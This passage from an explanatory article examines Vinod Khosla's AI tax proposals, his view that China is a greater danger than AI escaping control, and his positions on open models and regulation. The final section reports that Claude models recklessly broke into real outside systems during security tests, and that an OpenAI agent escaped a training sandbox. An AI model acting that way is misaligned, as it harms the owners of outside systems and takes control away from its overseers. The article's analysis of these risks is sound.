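| March 2026 (Shontell) | Investors, through capital gains tax at ordinary income rates | People earning under $100,000, who would pay no income tax from 2030 |
| June 2026 (Financial Times) | Investors, plus a 20% levy on AI computing and robot labour after 2030 | Workers who lose income to AI, then taxpayers earning under $75,000 |

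Khosla was tentative about universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Fortune (2024) called it the one solution he pointed to, but in his full essay he introduces it with "perhaps UBI?" and warns against taking drastic national action too early. The essay's summary is firmer, describing his vision as possible only with "a UBI-like mechanism".

In February 2026 he turned to tax. In a post quoted by TechSpot, he asked whether capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, should lose their preferential rate. The top federal rate on long-term gains is 20%, compared with 37% on ordinary income, and Khosla sees no reason to favour investors when AI is already shifting income to them from workers. A month later the question had become a campaign platform for 2028. He also mentioned basic income, robot taxes and a national wealth fund like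 Norway's, and told Shontell that these were "raw ideas" with plenty of flaws.

The June plan would give more to people who lose their work and much less to everyone else. Its tax rebate would go to about 75 million people who, by his figures, pay a total of about $75 billion, so it would average $1,000 each. They would get it only if money remained after paying workers affected by AI. He also added a levy on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to set charges for their models, despite saying that he is "not a fan of innovation taxes". A public fund would eventually own shares in AI companies. LPE Project reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, whose election as president Khosla had described to Harris as a nightmare, introduced a bill for an AI sovereign wealth fund on 18 June. The reprint of Khosla's article is dated three days earlier.

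Khosla opposes California's proposed one-off tax on billionaires' wealth. He told Shontell that it was "silly", because it would raise money only once and founders would leave for fear of being taxed again. He said he would stay. Fortune (2026) reported that the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, also wanted to stop the measure. A federal tax is harder to escape by moving to Texas, but a wealth tax reaches shares that billionaires never sell, which a capital gains tax doesn't.

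### Does the plan pay for itself?

Khosla said in March that his plan was "tax neutral", and the available figures partly support him. Internal Revenue Service figures for 2022 show that taxpayers with incomes below about $100,000 paid roughly 13% of all federal income tax, or about $270 billion. View from the Peak's *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition* cites a Tax Policy Center estimate that taxes on long-term gains and qualified dividends raised about $271 billion in 2025. If all of that income were taxed at 37% instead of 20% and nobody changed their behaviour, the government would collect an extra $230 billion, about $40 billion less than it would need to replace the tax paid by the lower earners.

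Investors would change their behaviour, however, because they owe the tax only when they sell. If they hold their shares until death, their heirs never pay income tax on the gain up to that point. In 2021 the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated that raising the top rate on gains to 39.6% would lose the government $33 billion over ten years if that rule stayed, and raise $113 billion if Congress abolished it. In his June article, which doesn't mention the rule, Khosla expects about $400 billion every year. Even doubling the 2025 receipts would add only $271 billion. A long boom in AI shares could increase the gains available to tax, but it would have to be very large to reach his figure.

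The March version also has a design problem at the $100,000 threshold. If a single person earning $100,000 owed no income tax and one earning a dollar more owed the normal amount, that extra dollar would add about $13,000 in tax. Exempting everybody's first $100,000 would avoid that jump but cost the government far more. Khosla was also wrong to tell Shontell that he would "make all taxes go away" for people below the threshold, because they would still pay 7.65% of their wages in payroll tax, which their employers match.

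In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026), Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresiano of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low rates and broad tax bases, argue against taxes and funds aimed at AI. They say a token tax would punish companies for adopting a useful technology, and that workers' share of national income has stayed roughly stable through a century of labour-saving machines. Khosla rejects this kind of argument from history, including when economists use it to predict new jobs.

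Their practical objection is harder to answer. A federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade reaches few of the people it should, partly because it is hard to prove that trade caused a particular layoff. Khosla's June plan would have officials decide whether AI caused a layoff, in an economy where about 63 million people left or lost a job in 2025. Bunn and Muresiano would instead improve ordinary unemployment insurance, which doesn't require anyone to make that decision.

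Khosla thinks the pot could approach a trillion dollars a year by the late 2030s. If half the labour force, about 85 million people, needed support, each would get about $11,800 a year. They could live on that only if prices had fallen nearly as far as his most optimistic figure. If only 20 million people needed support, each would get $50,000, and the plan would work even if prices hardly fell.

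### By permission of democracy

Khosla has used the line "capitalism is by permission of democracy" since at least 2024, but his use of it has become more pessimistic. In the essay it was a reason for confidence, because voters could choose to share the gains. He listed political opportunism as one of many obstacles, alongside technical failures, funding gaps and resistance from groups such as the Screen Actors Guild. In March 2026 he used it as a warning, telling Shontell that if 80% of the population were left behind, "they will revoke capitalism."

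Later that month he told a Washington conference that politics was the "single biggest danger to AI adoption", and that fear of AI would be the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election. *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish* (Munis, 2026) reports that he cited a New York bill to ban AI from giving medical or legal advice. Senator Maria Cantwell, who was on the panel with him, avoided endorsing his tax plan and said that Congress was "a little better at the near term". In June he told Harris that his biggest worry was that AI "may not be permitted", and that the public liked it about as much as ISIS.

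His tax plan is partly an attempt to get that permission. The June article says the plan needs the backing of 75 million voters, roughly the number who voted for Trump, and the rebate would go to about 75 million people. A rebate of $1,000 a year seems unlikely to reconcile someone to losing a career.

According to Lichtenberg, Khosla replied to Musk in July that money will stop mattering by 2036 only if politics allows it, and linked to his own 2024 essay. The essay describes a different political failure, in which voters permit the technology but a small elite then keeps the proceeds.

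## Why does he fear China more than AI that escapes human control?

Khosla thinks that AI is very unlikely to escape human control, and that whichever country leads in AI will shape the politics of much of the world. This is partly why he is so afraid of American voters turning against AI, since they can slow down only their own country. Between 2023 and 2026 he became less dismissive of the people he calls doomers, but he ranked China as the greater danger throughout.

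### What he has said about losing control

In 2015 someone on the question-and-answer site Quora asked Khosla about Musk's warning that AI was humankind's "biggest existential threat". *Top VC Says Gene Editing Is Riskier Than Artificial Intelligence* (Higginbotham, 2015) reports that Khosla called the concern "valid" but probably more manageable than Musk implied. He found the gene-editing technique CRISPR scarier.

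He was much ruder after ChatGPT appeared. At Cerebral Valley in November 2023, he told Newcomer that talk of sentient AI was "nonsensical" and came from academics with nothing better to do. He said the chance of such an AI "going wild" in the next 10 or 15 years was about the same as that of an asteroid hitting the Earth. But he accepted that cyberattacks and biological warfare were real risks, and had spent that morning at a meeting about the latter.

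A month later, at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference, he clarified that he meant an asteroid "destroying us all", according to *Vinod Khosla sees risk ahead* (Beltran, 2023). He said the risk from China was higher by "orders of magnitude". *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk* (Robison, 2023) quotes him adding that the danger from sentient AI was "sort of not worthy of a conversation".

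Khosla had softened by his 2024 essay, where he calls an independent, malevolent AI "probably the most significant threat AI poses" and says people must take it seriously. He wants much more spending on safety research and, eventually, a legal requirement for off switches. In slides from May 2025, he proposes to "overfund" safety without stopping progress, though he also calls doom talk a luxury of Ivy League academics.

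When Harris suggested in June 2026 that Khosla wasn't very concerned about alignment, Khosla answered, "I wouldn't say I'm not concerned." He said nobody could completely discount even the possibility of an AI deciding to take over the planet. But he was much more concerned about strong AI in the hands of Putin or Xi, which he thought was perhaps the largest risk of all in expected value (harm multiplied by probability).

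Khosla's usual phrase, "sentient AI", makes the danger sound more far-fetched than it is. Researchers who worry about losing control think a very capable AI can be dangerous if it pursues an aim its developers didn't intend, even if it has no feelings or self-awareness, because almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the system off. In the 2024 essay, Khosla cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who says current systems have no basis for self-awareness and can't set their own objectives. Only the claim about objectives is relevant, and it's less reassuring now that companies give AI agents a goal and let them choose the steps.

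### Altman's removal

Two days after the Cerebral Valley interview, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within a week. In an opinion piece for The Information, Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI catastrophe seriously. He also mocked the job title of one director, Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. At Brainstorm AI, he again said that misinformed board members had been "applying the wrong religion". Longer extracts from the opinion piece, in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI*, include his ranking of the risks. He rated the risk from sentient AI "vanishingly small", the risk from biological warfare medium, and the risk from a technologically superior China "large and looming".

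The board said instead that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which made it hard for them to do their job. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

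Khosla's explanation therefore looks wrong, or at best very incomplete. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the four directors who voted Altman out, and Khosla had just named him on stage as part of the team he had wanted to back. Effective altruism may have made some directors less patient with Altman, but any board has a problem if it can't rely on what its chief executive says.

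### The techno-economic war

Khosla was using the phrase "techno-economic war" before ChatGPT existed. According to a photo caption in Stars and Stripes (2023), he used it in a Bloomberg interview in May 2022 and predicted that the war would last two decades. He set out the full argument in *What is at stake in this AI based techno-economic war*, which he seems to have published in autumn 2023.

AI multiplies labour and expertise, so he expects the leading country's economy to grow much faster than its rival's. That country can then supply the rest of the world with nearly free AI doctors and teachers, and gains influence over the countries that use them. In the long run its political system spreads too. He told a forum in Washington in May 2024 that economic power "lets you influence social policy or ideology", as OODA Loop reported. His usual examples of regions that could come under this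 influence are Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America.

He wants the United States to respond with something like a wartime mobilisation, admitting far more skilled immigrants, restricting exports to China, and stopping foreign companies from opening AI research offices in the country. At Cerebral Valley he said he would ban TikTok "in a nanosecond", because the Chinese government could use it to influence Americans of all ages. He also thinks that an ageing, indebted China will become more dangerous as its power peaks, because it will be more desperate to win.

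It's plausible that AI will make the leading country richer, but the argument that its wealth will spread its political system is weaker. China has been the largest trading partner of Southeast Asia and Africa for well over a decade, and few countries there have copied its government. It's also unclear what winning means, because a second-placed country that is only a few months behind can offer the world AI doctors too.

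A short lead would be decisive if AI started improving itself so quickly that the follower could never catch up. Khosla told Newcomer in 2023 that GPT-5 would probably help to design GPT-6, with an "exponential effect". But fast self-improvement would also make it hardest for people to check what their systems were doing, so the case for racing is strongest when they are most likely to lose control.

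At Brainstorm AI, Khosla warned of a 95% probability that Chinese bots would be influential in the 2024 American election, and said he wouldn't be surprised by 100 million of them. American intelligence officials later judged that China was not trying to sway the presidential race, though it did interfere in some down-ballot races. In his 2024 essay, Khosla pointed to Russian interference instead.

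By March 2026 he sounded surprisingly mild about the Chinese system. He told Shontell, according to Fortune's transcript, "I couldn't argue that that's a bad system, I just don't like it." He even wondered whether he was "too brainwashed". These remarks are hard to reconcile with the wartime mobilisation, and even harder to reconcile with his fearing Chinese leadership more than the possible end of humanity.

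### Pauses and open models

Khosla opposes any slowdown in AI development because he fears China. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI, and Musk was among the first to sign. *A top venture capitalist says China’s ability to take risks* (Prakash, 2023) quotes Khosla's objection that China can "take many more risks, make many more errors". Khosla also said he "80%" suspected that Musk wanted the pause so that his own companies could catch up.

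For the same reason, he opposes releasing the best models openly, which would let anyone download and run them. He has otherwise long supported open-source software. Sun gave away important code in the 1980s, and his firm was an early investor in GitLab, a platform for writing software. In a remark reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI competition with China*, he limits his objection to state-of-the-art AI. At Cerebral Valley he said that keeping models closed would be good for America if it slowed China by six months or a year.

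Khosla made his best-known argument on the subject in March 2024. After he posted in defence of OpenAI over Musk's lawsuit, Marc Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?", referring to the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) describes what followed.

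Andreessen first took the comparison with the Manhattan Project literally. The project had armed guards and strict vetting, he wrote, but OpenAI had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and he assumed China was downloading the American laboratories' work every night. If so, keeping a model closed hides it from everyone except the main rival. He then called the comparison absurd, because AI "isn't nukes, it's math". Khosla conceded the point about security and said the government should provide and require better protection.

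LeCun also complained that people were lobbying to restrict open models, some invoking national security and others "the fantasy of existential risk". Two months later, according to Benzinga, he argued that only open models could give people a wide choice of AI assistants. In *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a conversation with Theo Jaffee and Sofia Puccini, Andreessen's business partner Horowitz defends open models as critical for security and competition.

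Events since then have weakened Khosla's case. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they are only months behind the leading American models. Gordon (2026) reports in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president* that developers and businesses around the world are adopting them, and that Airbnb's customer-service chatbot runs on one from Alibaba. If Khosla is right that a country gains influence by supplying the world with cheap AI, China is gaining it by giving models away, and the United States would do well to give some away too.

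The risk of misuse is a better argument than China for keeping the most capable models closed. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can strip out its safeguards. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could then run it without supervision. Khosla accepts that this risk is real, but he seldom uses it to argue against open models.

### Regulation, Biden and Trump

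In the 2024 essay, Khosla's rule is "no regulation before its time", but he doesn't explain how to tell when that time has come. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Khosla called the order "okay" and was glad that much of it took account of his worry about slowing down.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, was a harder test of the rule. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) describes a bill against the use of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, risks that Khosla calls real. It would also have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, which is close to the off switches in his essay. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a statement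 from his office that AI companies' voluntary promises are unenforceable and seldom turn out well for the public.

Khosla backs Trump's AI policy even though he said in 2024 that Trump had "depraved values". He told Shontell that he mostly agreed with the policy, and a moment later that he agreed with "all" of it. He can't agree with all of it if he still holds his earlier views. He had "absolutely" supported Biden's ban on selling advanced chips to China, but Gordon reports that Trump has rolled back some restrictions and considered letting Nvidia sell China a limited number of AI chips in return for a cut of the revenue. Khosla also considers skilled immigration America's main advantage in the race and has criticised Trump's immigration policy.

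### A race towards a cliff

Harris put the main objection to Khosla. He argued that nobody would worry about China getting there first if there were a reasonable chance that the United States and China were racing towards a cliff. Khosla must therefore think the probability of catastrophe is low if he ranks China as the greater danger. Khosla replied, "Existential risk. Right," and Harris moved on.

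The objection is easier to assess as a choice between racing and slowing down. Suppose that slowing down lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by *b* and raises the probability of Chinese dominance by *a*. Slowing down is then the better choice if:

*b* × (harm from catastrophe) > *a* × (harm from Chinese dominance)

If slowing down makes Chinese dominance ten percentage points more likely and catastrophe one point less likely, the United States should slow down as long as catastrophe is more than ten times as bad as Chinese dominance. Most people would say that human extinction is far worse than that. Khosla can avoid the conclusion by assuming that slowing down would barely reduce the chance of catastrophe, which his asteroid comparison implies.

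Published estimates don't support the comparison. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000,000 from asteroids and comets, and about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. Ord based the asteroid figure on surveys of the sky, but the AI figure is a judgement that many people think is far too high. More sceptical forecasters also give much higher odds than Khosla, though. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, which is thousands of times Ord's figure for asteroids.

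Khosla was talking about only 10 or 15 years. On Ord's figure, the asteroid risk over 15 years is about 1 in 7 million. No one knows enough about future AI to be confident that its risk is that low, and he may have meant only that the risk was very small. But his own method of investing ought to make him take small probabilities seriously. By his arithmetic, the possible payoff from OpenAI justified a bet with a one-in-fifty chance of success, and a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe should be taken just as seriously.

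His better argument is that an American slowdown might not prevent a catastrophe, because China would keep developing the same dangerous technology, perhaps with less care. This argument holds even if the danger is large. But it is an argument against America slowing down alone, and a good reason to seek an agreement that binds both countries. Khosla calls such treaties "a fool's errand" because nobody can verify how a country uses AI.

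He is probably right about the use of AI, but training the most advanced models takes many specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding. The export controls he supports also depend on governments being able to track chips. According to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026), a congressional hearing on 23 September examined whether the US and China could reach a binding and verifiable agreement. LeCun argued in 2024 that China's government worries more about losing control of AI than democratic governments do, so China may be more willing to agree than Khosla assumes.

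### The warnings of autumn 2026

Loss of control has become less hypothetical since Khosla dismissed it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, and the models were carrying out the kind of task they had been set. The models were a long way from taking over anything, but these cases show that capable systems can do real harm without being sentient or malevolent.

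Two months later, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, gave a public lecture described in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* (Dellinger, 2026). He said the chance of an AI takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip" if laboratories built as fast as they could without intervention, but he doesn't expect them to go that fast. In September he had put the overall chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and acknowledged that these were subjective judgements.

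Khosla's 2024 essay cites Christiano as evidence that alignment problems are real but solvable. In April 2023, however, Christiano had published a 22% estimate for an AI takeover. The essay also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the claim that people can keep AI under control with careful planning, but Russell had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. Both men think the problem may be solvable, but they are far more worried about it than Khosla is.

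Khosla says he was betting on Altman when he invested, but Altman has also moved away from Khosla's view. In September he agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "need to pace the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026). On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, also reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it.

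Altman and Brockman share Khosla's worry that a careful developer could fall behind, so they want the rules to apply to everyone. But they don't say who would enforce the rules, and an agreement that left out Chinese laboratories would not answer Khosla's objection.

If Khosla has replied to any of these warnings, the press has given it little attention. His July reply to Musk, which Lichtenberg reported, came before the warnings.
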